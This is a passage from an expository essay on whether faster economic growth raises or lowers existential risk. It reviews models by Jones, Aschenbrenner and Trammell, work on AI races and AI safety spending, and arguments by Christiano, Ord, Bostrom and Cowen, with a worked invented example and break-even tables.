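Macroeconomists commonly estimate γ at between 1 and 2. In that range, people four times as rich would give up a much larger share of their income for the same reduction in danger. Jones showed that they might move so many resources into saving lives that consumption would grow much more slowly than it could. In a "Russian roulette" version of his model, each new idea carries a small chance of killing everyone, and people eventually stop inventing things if γ is above 1. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the shift toward saving lives a "pivot to safety" and notes that growth isn't harmful in Jones's main model, although it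 competes with safety for researchers.

### Consumption against safety

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied this reasoning to dangers that threaten everyone at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, later worked at OpenAI. In his model, people can work on consumption or on safety, which includes pollution control, arms treaties and secure laboratories. Within each, they can produce things or do research. The yearly hazard is:

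hazard = constant × (total consumption)^ε ÷ (total safety output)^β

The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the danger, and β measures how strongly safety output lowers it. Aschenbrenner used totals instead of amounts per person because dangers such as a leaked pathogen depend on how much hazardous work the whole world does.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and β is 0.4. If the fraction of effort that people put into safety never changes, consumption and safety output double together, and each doubling raises the yearly hazard by 7%, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. But if safety output quadruples while consumption doubles, the hazard falls by 19%.

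Aschenbrenner found that people would make this shift as they got richer, as long as ε was only moderately larger than β. Even impatient people who cared only about themselves would do so, because a catastrophe would kill them too. Risk would rise at first and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution. If ε is much larger than β and new discoveries quickly get harder to make, no amount of effort prevents an eventual catastrophe. If ε is smaller than β, risk falls even without a shift towards safety.

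Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replaced this with a simpler model. Technology, A, grows at a fixed rate and sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, by paying for protection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard is now:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level, x halves and the hazard falls by half. New technology always adds danger in this model, but whenever β is larger than α, it also gives people the resources to remove more danger than it added.

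At first, people are too poor to want to give up any consumption, so x is 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, x starts to fall. Whether they survive in the long run depends on γ. If γ is above 1, extra consumption eventually matters so little that people push the hazard towards zero quickly enough to keep its total over time finite. If γ is exactly 1, the yearly hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years, and the total still grows without limit. If γ is below 1, the yearly hazard settles at a constant level.

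Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated this with 2% growth, a discount rate of 2% and a γ of 1.5. They started in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and chose the other figures so that the yearly hazard is now about 0.1%. In the simulation, the hazard starts to fall in about 2049, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

The "time of perils" in this simulation is very long, with less than a tenth of the remaining danger coming before the peak. Two centuries from now, people could consume about 55 times as much as they do today, but they would give up nearly nine-tenths of that for safety. They would still consume about six times as much as now, and the yearly hazard would be about 0.08%, only slightly below today's. Almost everyone would eventually work on safety, which some readers find implausible, but this is less strange if advanced technology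 makes ordinary life very cheap and a few products very dangerous.

### More danger now, less in total

Growth can raise risk now and still lower the total. Suppose, as an invented example, the world must spend 50 years at a yearly risk of 0.1% and then 50 years at 0.3% before it becomes safe. The hazards add up to 0.2, so the chance of survival is exp(−0.2), or 81.9%. If the world develops twice as fast, it spends 25 years at each level, and the chance of survival is 90.5%.

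| | Chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years | Chance of catastrophe in total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| Twice as fast | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Over those 50 years, people in the faster world would face nearly twice as much risk as people in the slower world, so they would have good reason to feel less safe. But by the end they would be out of danger, while the slower world would be about to enter its most dangerous period.

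Stagnation is far worse than either. If the world stagnated for 500 years at a yearly risk of 0.3%, its chance of surviving that period would be only 22%. If it stagnated earlier, when the yearly risk was 0.1%, the chance would be 61%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to how it was in 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and if the world were sent back often enough, one of them would eventually end in catastrophe.

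The benefit depends on how far growth moves the world ahead. In the 2024 simulation, a sudden leap of ten years raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of a fairly small risk. But if output rose 10% above its path for five years and then returned to it, the cumulative hazard would increase by about 0.05 percentage points, because people would have more dangerous technology for a while without reaching safety any sooner.

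Christiano's distinction between wealth and pace effects also applies to this model. People at a given level of technology usually make the same sacrifices for safety however quickly they reached it. Their growing wealth explains why the danger eventually fades, while faster growth helps only by reducing the years spent at each dangerous level. The one exception is that people who expect faster growth in the future have more to lose, so they have a reason to be more careful now.

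### When each step carries the danger

The gain in the example disappears if the danger is a transition risk. Suppose the first half of the journey carries a hazard of 0.05 and the second half 0.15, however long they take. The total hazard is 0.2, so the chance of survival is 81.9% at any speed. Stagnation is no longer deadly either, since a world that stopped for good after the first half would have a 95.1% chance of surviving, though it would never get the benefits of the second half.

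Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the yearly hazard depend on the pace of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), which plays the same role as the growth elasticity e. If people's precautions don't change, faster growth therefore does harm only when ζ is above 1.

In the model, precautions can make faster development reduce risk. With ζ = 1.5, β = 2 and γ = 1.5, briefly doubling the pace of development would raise the hazard from that stretch of development by 41% if people took no extra care. Instead, the hazard falls by 38%, because people give up more consumption in years when they face more danger, and this protects them from every risky experiment under way.

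Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates this effect. Some safety measures, such as testing sewage for new diseases, can catch leaks from many laboratories at once, but others, such as protective equipment, must be provided at each one. The effect also appears only once people have begun making sacrifices. In their simulation this happens in about 2049, and the threshold for ζ is 1 until then.

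In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, zero growth can't be safest because, as long as any state risk exists, a stagnant world faces it for ever.

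But a positive rate could still be lower than the present one. Suppose that state risks add up to 0.15 at the ordinary pace and transition risks to 0.05, and that ζ is 2. At s times the ordinary pace:

total hazard = 0.15/s + 0.05 × s

This is smallest when s is about 1.7, so the world should speed up. If we swap the two figures, it is smallest when s is about 0.58, so the world should slow down by more than 40%. 2PM concludes from the paper that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. That doesn't follow, because the current pace could still be too fast even if stagnation is ruled out.

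### One planner for the whole world

All these results assume that a single planner weighs consumption against safety for everyone. Such a planner would have no reason to build nuclear missiles because it would have no rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion that began in 2019, one commenter argues that fear of losing to a rival can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. If so, greater wealth might pay for a faster arms race.

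One possible reply is that impatience leads to more neglect of safety than rivalry does, and that the models already allow for impatience. A country with a quarter of the world's output that ignored everyone else's losses might undervalue safety by a factor of about four. With a discount rate of 2%, the whole future counts for about as much as the next 50 years would at full weight, even if it could last for millions of years. But this reply fails if rivals, besides neglecting safety, spend money on making the world more dangerous, as they do in an arms race.

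*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and its product more dangerous. Extra wealth for each firm always brings advanced AI sooner, but it can make that AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how large, and so how competitive, the market is. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

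Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) finds some support for Aschenbrenner's view. If racing makes the competitors richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop. But they often stop at a point that is worse for everyone than the one a planner would choose. Trust between them helps, and so does a large lead, because the leader can then be careful and still win.

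Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result. In one of their examples, safeguards improve only with time, regardless of economic growth, and divide the hazard by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows slower than linearly, the total hazard is finite and people may survive. If it grows faster than linearly, catastrophe is certain. This is an extreme version of the problem with laws and treaties that take a fixed number of years.

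### How much depends on the assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the earlier model for making consumption the source of danger. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his argument, he thinks technological growth is a more plausible source of the most worrying risks. If he is right, people could cut their consumption without becoming much safer. The 2024 version partly addresses this criticism by letting technology raise the hazard. But it still assumes that people can always buy enough safety by giving up consumption, and nobody has shown this is true for engineered diseases or advanced AI.

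The exponents may also change. If safety measures against a technology are weak today but will work well once the technology matures, an economist who measured ε and β now would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was unavoidable. Society could switch to safer products, which would lower ε without anyone consuming less. The models can't predict either change because both depend on the details of particular technologies.

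For state risks, passing through the peak in risk twice as fast halves the hazard from the peak, however high it is. The case for speed therefore doesn't depend on the peak being low, as one commenter suspected it might in a forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*. A high peak does make stopping before it more attractive, at least to people who would accept a shorter future in exchange for a safer next century.

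Growth can also shorten civilisation's expected future without changing its chance of surviving for ever. If we set γ at 0.5 and leave the simulation's other figures unchanged, the yearly hazard eventually settles at 0.5%, after which civilisation lasts another 200 years or so on average. If the world stagnated with the hazard at today's 0.1%, the average would be about 1,000 years. Neither world would survive indefinitely, so both would score equally badly on a measure that counts only permanent survival.

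Even with γ above 1, survival in the model depends on continued growth. With the simulation's figures, catastrophe is certain unless technology keeps growing faster than the fifth power of time. Since growth must eventually slow, lasting safety would have to come from something outside the model, such as a technology or political settlement that eliminates a danger. People might achieve that, but the rising value of life doesn't guarantee that they will.

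### When AI brings both the growth and the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when people should accept a risk of extinction for faster growth from AI. In the simplest form of his model, each year of AI development raises consumption and carries the same chance of killing everyone, and people choose when to stop development.

Suppose that consumption grows by 10% a year, the yearly risk is 1%, and a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. Another year of development is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. At that point, the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing everything equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

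| γ | When to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| 3 | After 2.4 years | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

A small change in γ therefore makes the difference between accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction and stopping almost at once. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, sums up Jones's finding that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk for cautious people. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already close to it.

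Longer lives are different because they add years instead of making each year slightly better. We can see how much they matter by supposing that AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. This table shows the largest risk worth taking if people discount the future by 1% a year, 1% of them die each year, and the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| What AI brings | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
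|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 36% | 5% | 2% |
| Unlimited consumption | Almost any risk | 7% | 3% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 59% | 29% | 27% |

These figures are illustrative, but they follow the pattern in Jones's results. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reviews his model and says that explosive growth is worth the risk only if γ is close to 1 or people expect to live much longer. All of this leaves out future generations. Anyone who cares about them as much as about people alive now would accept much less risk, because extinction would deprive them of the whole future, while the benefits of taking the risk would mostly go to people alive now.

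Jones's model also gives a reason to get rich before building advanced AI. If γ is 2, people with twice the consumption would value a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and wouldn't start the development in the first table. But this argument holds only if the growth doesn't bring AI forward by the same amount, and growth from making more chips probably would.

### How much to spend on AI risk

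*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large.

American officials value a life at around $10 million when they judge safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. That could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for 20 years if the money removed the whole risk, or about 1% a year if it removed only a fifth. In a fuller model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even without counting future generations. In the United States that would be about $330 billion a year, thousands of times what philanthropists gave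 to AI safety in 2024.

These calculations show how much spending would be worthwhile, not how much anyone will spend. But they can be used to estimate how safety budgets might respond to growth if people spent in line with the value of their lives. With a γ of 1.5, someone who becomes 1% richer would pay about 1.75% more for the same reduction in risk. In the earlier model of research, safety resources had to rise by about 1.6% for every 1% rise in capability resources to keep up. The wealth effect would be just enough if 1% of growth raised capability resources by 1%, but far too small if it raised them by 3%, as it might in an investment boom.

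Turning money into protection also takes time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. What it learns about safety makes every later model less dangerous. Its computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much. It can then follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety.

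In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the laboratory does safety research first and then follows the original path, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the 8% depends on safety research being productive enough, which nobody has measured. The delay works because computing power keeps growing while the dangerous research is on hold. An economy-wide slowdown would delay that research too, but would leave the laboratory with less computing power to spend on safety.

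## Adding up the effects, and the mistakes to avoid

Faster growth shortens the time people spend exposed to war and accidents, but it may leave safety research less advanced when dangerous AI arrives. To find out which effect is larger, we have to measure both in terms of the cumulative hazard H.

### A checklist

1. State the change in growth: how large it is, how long it lasts, where it happens and what causes it.
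2. Choose a stretch of development, and end it at a level of development instead of a date. Over the first 100 years, one of Aschenbrenner's graphs seems to show faster growth raising the risk of extinction, as a commenter noticed in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. A faster world reaches the dangerous stages sooner, so an early cut-off date makes it look worse.
3. List the dangers that could ruin the whole future during that stretch, and the safeguards against each.
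4. Give each danger a hazard H at the ordinary pace and a growth elasticity e. With a speed factor of s, the new hazard is H × s^(e−1). If a safeguard takes calendar time, raise e for the danger it guards against, and don't count the safeguard again elsewhere.
5. Treat AI separately. Estimate how much growth adds to the resources for safety work and for capability work, and how much faster each field advances as a result.
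6. Allow for what richer societies spend on safety. Both worlds are equally rich at a given level of development, so H already includes most of this spending. Add only what the faster world would spend beyond that, such as extra safety research before AI arrives.
7. Add up the hazards and compare the chances of survival, exp(−H). Then change each doubtful input and see whether the answer changes with it.

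The first step is hard because economists disagree about which changes last. The economist Tyler Cowen contrasts two accounts of growth. In Robert Solow's model, a country that loses factories in a war earns more from each new one, so it invests more and returns to its old path. Cowen compares this to a lobster growing back a lost limb. In models with increasing returns, a larger economy produces more new ideas, so any loss compounds, like the loss of a colony of fertile rabbits. A one-off gift of machinery would have only a temporary effect in the first account, but in the second it would keep widening the country's lead.

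Even a lasting rise in growth may only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives the example of farming, which people invented independently in at least five parts of the world. Whoever started first probably didn't change the eventual speed of history, only when it increased. If so, we should treat the change as a head start of some number of years rather than a permanently higher s.

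### An invented case

The figures in this case are invented. Suppose the economy runs 25% faster over a stretch of development that would normally take 50 years. The hazards from nature, war and accidents are the same as in the earlier example and add up to 0.1505. With the same elasticities, the faster economy reduces this total by 0.0148, to 0.1357.

For AI, suppose growth gives both fields 25% more workers, with parallelisation exponents of 0.5 for safety work and 0.8 for capability work. By the time dangerous AI arrives, safety researchers have made 1.25^(0.5−0.8), or 93.5%, of the progress they would otherwise have made. If the hazard from AI is inversely proportional to that progress, it rises by 6.9%. This is the same as giving AI a growth elasticity of 1.3.

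The result depends on how dangerous AI was to begin with.

| | AI hazard 0.10, ordinary pace | AI hazard 0.10, 25% faster | AI hazard 0.30, ordinary pace | AI hazard 0.30, 25% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, war and accidents | 0.1505 | 0.1357 | 0.1505 | 0.1357 |
| AI | 0.1000 | 0.1069 | 0.3000 | 0.3208 |
| Total | 0.2505 | 0.2426 | 0.4505 | 0.4565 |
| Chance of survival | 77.8% | 78.5% | 63.7% | 63.4% |

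The two effects cancel when 6.9% of the AI hazard equals 0.0148, so the break-even hazard is about 0.21, or a 19% chance of catastrophe from AI. Growth helps below that level and harms above it. For a very small speed-up, the break-even hazard is slightly higher, at about 0.235.

This calculation uses 1.25 both as the speed of the whole economy and as the size of the research workforce, and the two give slightly different timings. The economy covers the 50 years of development in 40 years, but dangerous AI arrives after about 42. This small mismatch matters because the effects we are comparing are also small. If people remain exposed to war and accidents until AI arrives, the reduction in those hazards is only 0.0086, and the break-even falls from 0.21 to about 0.12.

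Other inputs matter even more. This table goes back to the original timing and changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Growth helps if the AI hazard is below | As a chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 19% |
| War hazard is 0.017 instead of 0.10 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Elasticity of war is 0 | 0.32 | 28% |
| Elasticity of war is 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Exponents differ by 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 0.66 | 48% |
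| Half the extra research effort comes from faster researchers, as Grace expected | 0.44 | 35% |
| Capability resources rise 3% for each 1% of extra output | 0.03 | 3% |
| Safety resources rise 1.75% for each 1% of extra output | Any level | Any level |

The median AI researcher in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or 10%. With the original inputs, growth helps at either figure. With the smaller war hazard, it helps at 5% and does harm at 10%. The AI Futures Project judges that full-speed development carries a 75% risk, which is above every break-even in the table except the last. People who agree completely about economics can therefore disagree about whether growth helps, because they disagree about AI risk or about how likely a nuclear war is to ruin the future permanently.

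### Speeding up or steering

In every version of the case, the effect is small relative to the change in growth. With an AI hazard of 0.10, running the world economy 25% faster for decades reduces the total hazard by 0.0079. Reducing the AI hazard directly by 8% would have about the same effect. Under the same assumptions, that would take about 9% more safety progress, and therefore about 18% more safety researchers. About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, so this means hiring about 200 more. The number needed might be several times higher, but hiring them would still be far easier than speeding up the world economy by a quarter.

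In 2014 Christiano rated differential progress, which advances some kinds of knowledge relative to others, about ten times as high as progress in general. He reasoned that speeding up everything barely changes how quickly people create problems relative to how quickly they solve them, and that this ratio is what matters.

He allowed that the harmful part of progress might be something other than dangerous technologies. Wealth might be harmful even if technology were good, if it were safest to be as poor as possible for a given level of knowledge. Or population growth might be harmful while everything else helped. We can't tell which parts are good from the past benefits of progress, because all the parts produced those benefits together. He thought someone could have made the same argument in 1500, and that nothing since then had discredited it.

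In an essay for Forethought, Ord points out that if progress as a whole were harmful but some parts of it were good, the remaining parts would have to be worse than the whole. Suppose a year of progress in all areas does one unit of net harm, even though moral and political progress contributes two units of good. Everything else must then do three units of harm. So someone who defends progress by pointing to its best parts may end up with a reason to delay science or economic growth.

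Christiano's own priorities were milder. He would rather help people think and make decisions together than automate their work, and he would rather understand where AI was heading than get it there sooner. He expected trying to understand AI to affect the world much less than trying to build it, but didn't think that settled which was more useful. In the discussion below the essay, he guessed that progress in the social sciences was good on this measure and progress in the hard sciences was bad. He also thought institutions improve mostly because people inside them try to run them better.

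The most persistent critic in that discussion thought people knew how to speed up progress but not how to steer it, and doubted that anyone could tell whether a new direction would be better. Christiano answered that research on institutions and decision-making had succeeded before and could again. Another participant thought that even in 1800 or 1900, such work, for example on international cooperation or better legal systems, would almost certainly have done more good than trying to reduce specific risks, and might well have done more than general progress. The critic found it hard to tell what this meant in practice. The other participant partly agreed, because people tend to make the easy, concrete improvements without special encouragement.

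The critic was right that importance isn't enough. If steering matters ten times as much but is twenty times as hard, a person should work on speed. But his claim that nobody can reliably steer is too strong. The Montreal Protocol phased out a group of dangerous gases without stopping other work in chemistry, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. In both cases people could identify the dangerous product. AI is closer to a whole field whose dangers are still unclear, which is much harder to steer.

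Far fewer people work on steering than on growth, so an extra person may achieve more there. Another reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that some unusually good opportunities, perhaps in reducing poverty, might still offset a tenfold difference. That is a good reason to compare particular projects instead of whole categories.

### What arriving sooner is worth

So far the calculation includes only the chance of survival. If civilisation survives, growth also makes its achievements come sooner, which some people think is enormously valuable.

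In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Our local group of galaxy clusters contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. The loss would be far larger if computers could run human minds.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

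Ord turns this into a general method. He draws the value of human life in each year as a curve and measures the total value of the future by the area under it. Arriving a year sooner shifts the whole curve a year to the left. If the end of humanity has a fixed date, the gain is approximately:

(value of the final year − value of this year) × number of years gained

If humanity's end also comes sooner, people lose a year at today's level. But raising the chance of survival multiplies the expected value of the whole future.

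Suppose humanity could last a million years, each worth 1,000 times as much as the present one. Reaching that future a year early gains 999 times the value of this year. The whole future is worth a billion times as much as this year, so raising the chance of survival by one part in a million gains 1,000 times the value of this year, which is almost the same. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve, because advancing everything by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive.

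In the invented case with an AI hazard of 0.10, growth gets people to the end of the 50-year stretch ten years early and multiplies their chance of survival by 1.0079. For a million-year future, the improvement in survival is worth about 800 times as much as arriving ten years early. Early arrival would matter more only if the future lasted less than about 1,300 years. So for anyone who expects a long future, including the value of early arrival barely changes the break-even point.

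Cowen makes a stronger case for growth, because he cares about compounding as well as arriving early. He calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. An income of $500 takes about 80 years to reach $25,000 at 5% growth and 393 years at 1%. He also rejects the usual practice of giving less weight to benefits because they come later. He concludes that societies should aim for the highest rate of growth they can sustain, with leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment counted as part of wealth.

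His conclusion holds over a century or two, and Christiano would agree. Whether it holds over longer periods depends on whether growth ever stops. Suppose income can rise to at most 1,000 times its present level. An economy growing at 2% gets there in 349 years, and one growing at 3% gets there in 234. People in the faster economy are much richer for more than three centuries, and then the difference disappears. In a million-year future, the gain is at most 115 years' worth, or about one part in 9,000.

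The answer changes if the value of each year keeps growing exponentially. With 2% growth for ever, arriving a year early makes every later year 2% better, which is worth as much as a 2% increase in the chance of survival. Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for very long. If civilisation instead spread through space in all directions, the value of each year might grow with the cube of time. A year's head start in a million-year future would then still add only about four parts in a million to its total value.

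Cowen accepts that his argument for growth weakens if the world is likely to end soon, since growth takes time to compound. Stability is one of his main aims, and he cites a list of sixty past civilisations that lasted about 400 years on average. He also thinks the Shah of Iran tried to modernise so quickly that the country later went backwards. His concern for stability puts him closer to the people who worry about catastrophe than his enthusiasm for growth suggests.

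Speed matters far more to someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Bostrom notes that such a person would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during any delay. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If advanced technology could halt ageing, getting it a year sooner might save most of them, which on this view could justify adding more than half a percentage point to the risk of extinction. Someone who gives full weight to a million years of future people would accept an added risk of only about one in a million to get it a year sooner.

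### Common mistakes

Past growth has made people much better off, but that doesn't show that faster growth improves the long run. In 1900 fewer than a quarter of American households had running water, and Americans today are at least five times as rich as they were then. We can't infer from these gains whether the Cuban Missile Crisis would have ended better or worse if the world had reached it ten years earlier. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that all the historical evidence about living standards could be irrelevant if progress has also been bringing humanity's end closer. Economists often miss this because their models have no end. Ord found this way of modelling progress "troublingly reminiscent of a Ponzi scheme". In these models, a burst of progress gives each generation the standard of living that the next would have had, and no generation loses out because none is the last.

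Another mistake is to count what growth gives to safety and forget what it gives to everyone else. Suppose growth gives both safety and capability research 10% more staff. A safety charity would have more income and a larger team, and would reasonably think things were going well. But with exponents of 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for capability, safety research would be about 3% less advanced when dangerous AI arrived than it would have been without the extra staff in both fields.

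Something similar happens with benefits that need time to mature. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagined that genetic engineering might produce a generation of extraordinarily intelligent people, who would take about 15 years to grow up and begin to dominate AI research. Growth might bring the genetic engineering forward, but the children wouldn't grow up any faster, so AI would be more likely to arrive before they were ready. It is just as tempting to make the opposite mistake and conclude from AI budgets alone that growth is dangerous, without considering how growth changes the number of wars likely to happen before AI arrives.

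Wealth effects are easy to mistake for pace effects. Another commenter wanted people to develop advanced AI in a society with plenty of trust and little scarcity. Scarcity depends mainly on wealth, so it gives no reason to prefer one speed of growth to another. Trust might depend on the pace of growth, though the evidence is mixed.

People also argue about slower growth as if it meant no growth. One commenter observed that a world stuck at the technology of the Roman Empire would never have to worry about unfriendly AI, but wouldn't be a good world for that reason. Someone replied that if everyone suddenly received unlimited computing power, humanity would be dead within hours. We can't tell from either extreme whether 2% growth is better than 2.5%. Ord treats the choice between progress and stagnation as a separate question.

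Finally, growth in different places has different effects. Cowen uses the Solow model to explain why poor countries can catch up quickly. They have few machines, so each new one adds a lot to output. Chinese growth from the 1980s was largely catch-up growth. Eliminating malaria and providing communications in refugee camps, two examples from a commenter in the 2013 discussion, could do enormous good without raising Yudkowsky's worry.

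Catch-up growth speeds up research at the frontier a little because, as Cowen notes, inventors have more reason to create a product when they can sell it to more people. If a country with 1% of world output doubled its income, the world market would grow by about 1%. The same amount of growth in the form of AI data centres would bring dangerous AI forward by much more and do almost nothing for people in poverty, so it makes little sense to give both kinds of growth the same elasticities.

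### What a negative sign would justify

If someone works through the checklist and concludes that faster growth does harm, it doesn't follow that they should try to slow the economy. Yudkowsky himself did not make slowing it a priority, and he called the wish to increase growth "extremely understandable".

We can see why from the invented case with an AI hazard of 0.30, in which growth is harmful. Running the world economy 1% slower, so that it grew by 1.98% a year instead of 2%, would reduce the total hazard by about 0.0002. After 50 years, output would be 1% lower, a loss of about $2 trillion a year if we start from world output in 2019. In the same model, adding one or two safety researchers to a field of 1,100 would reduce the hazard by as much. This comparison relies on a simple formula and shouldn't be taken literally, but the formula would have to be wrong by a factor of many thousands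 for the slowdown to be the better choice.

Christiano believed that most people underestimate how much growth improves lives, and that for the next few generations it should be one of an altruist's main concerns. Slowing growth substantially would hurt people alive today, and especially their children and grandchildren. He was as uncomfortable with harming them for the sake of the distant future as he would be with harming them for his own advantage.

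Some ways of slowing down also cannot be undone. One reader of his essay listed a "scorched earth" strategy among the options, meaning destroying resources now so that nobody could misuse them later. Another replied that this was irreversible, whereas governments can repeal a mistaken regulation. Since a modest change in the war hazard or the exponents can change the sign of growth's effect, any response to a negative answer should be easy to undo.

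If only the most cautious countries gave up growth, less cautious ones would develop more of the dangerous technology. Cowen argues that someone will have tanks and nuclear weapons whatever peaceful societies decide, so it matters that the more benevolent societies are richer and more technologically advanced. An agreement among the leading AI developers to slow capability work would avoid most of this problem without making the rest of the economy poorer.

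If faster growth is bad on balance, that could still affect smaller decisions. Yudkowsky, for example, was reluctant to publish his ideas for faster growth, which included a network of electric self-driving cars. Someone in his position with little to gain can reasonably leave the ideas unpublished. A scientist choosing between two equally interesting careers could pick the one less likely to speed up AI.

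One commenter asked whether this reluctance was just a bias towards the way things are, and whether a good person would look for chances to reduce growth if it were already two percentage points higher. Someone who would refuse either to raise growth or to lower it needs a reason to refuse both. The usual reason is that taking something away from people is worse than failing to give it to them. Christiano gave that distinction less weight than most people do. This made the problem harder for him, because failing to promote growth then starts to look like a harm too.

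Voters can't always choose a more targeted option. As another commenter noted, no candidate is likely to stand for exactly the policy a voter wants, so the voter may have to choose between a package with more growth and one with less. Even then, the candidates will probably differ in how they would handle a nuclear crisis or regulate AI. In the invented case with an AI hazard of 0.10, a policy that cut the war hazard by a tenth would do more good than speeding up the whole economy by 25%.
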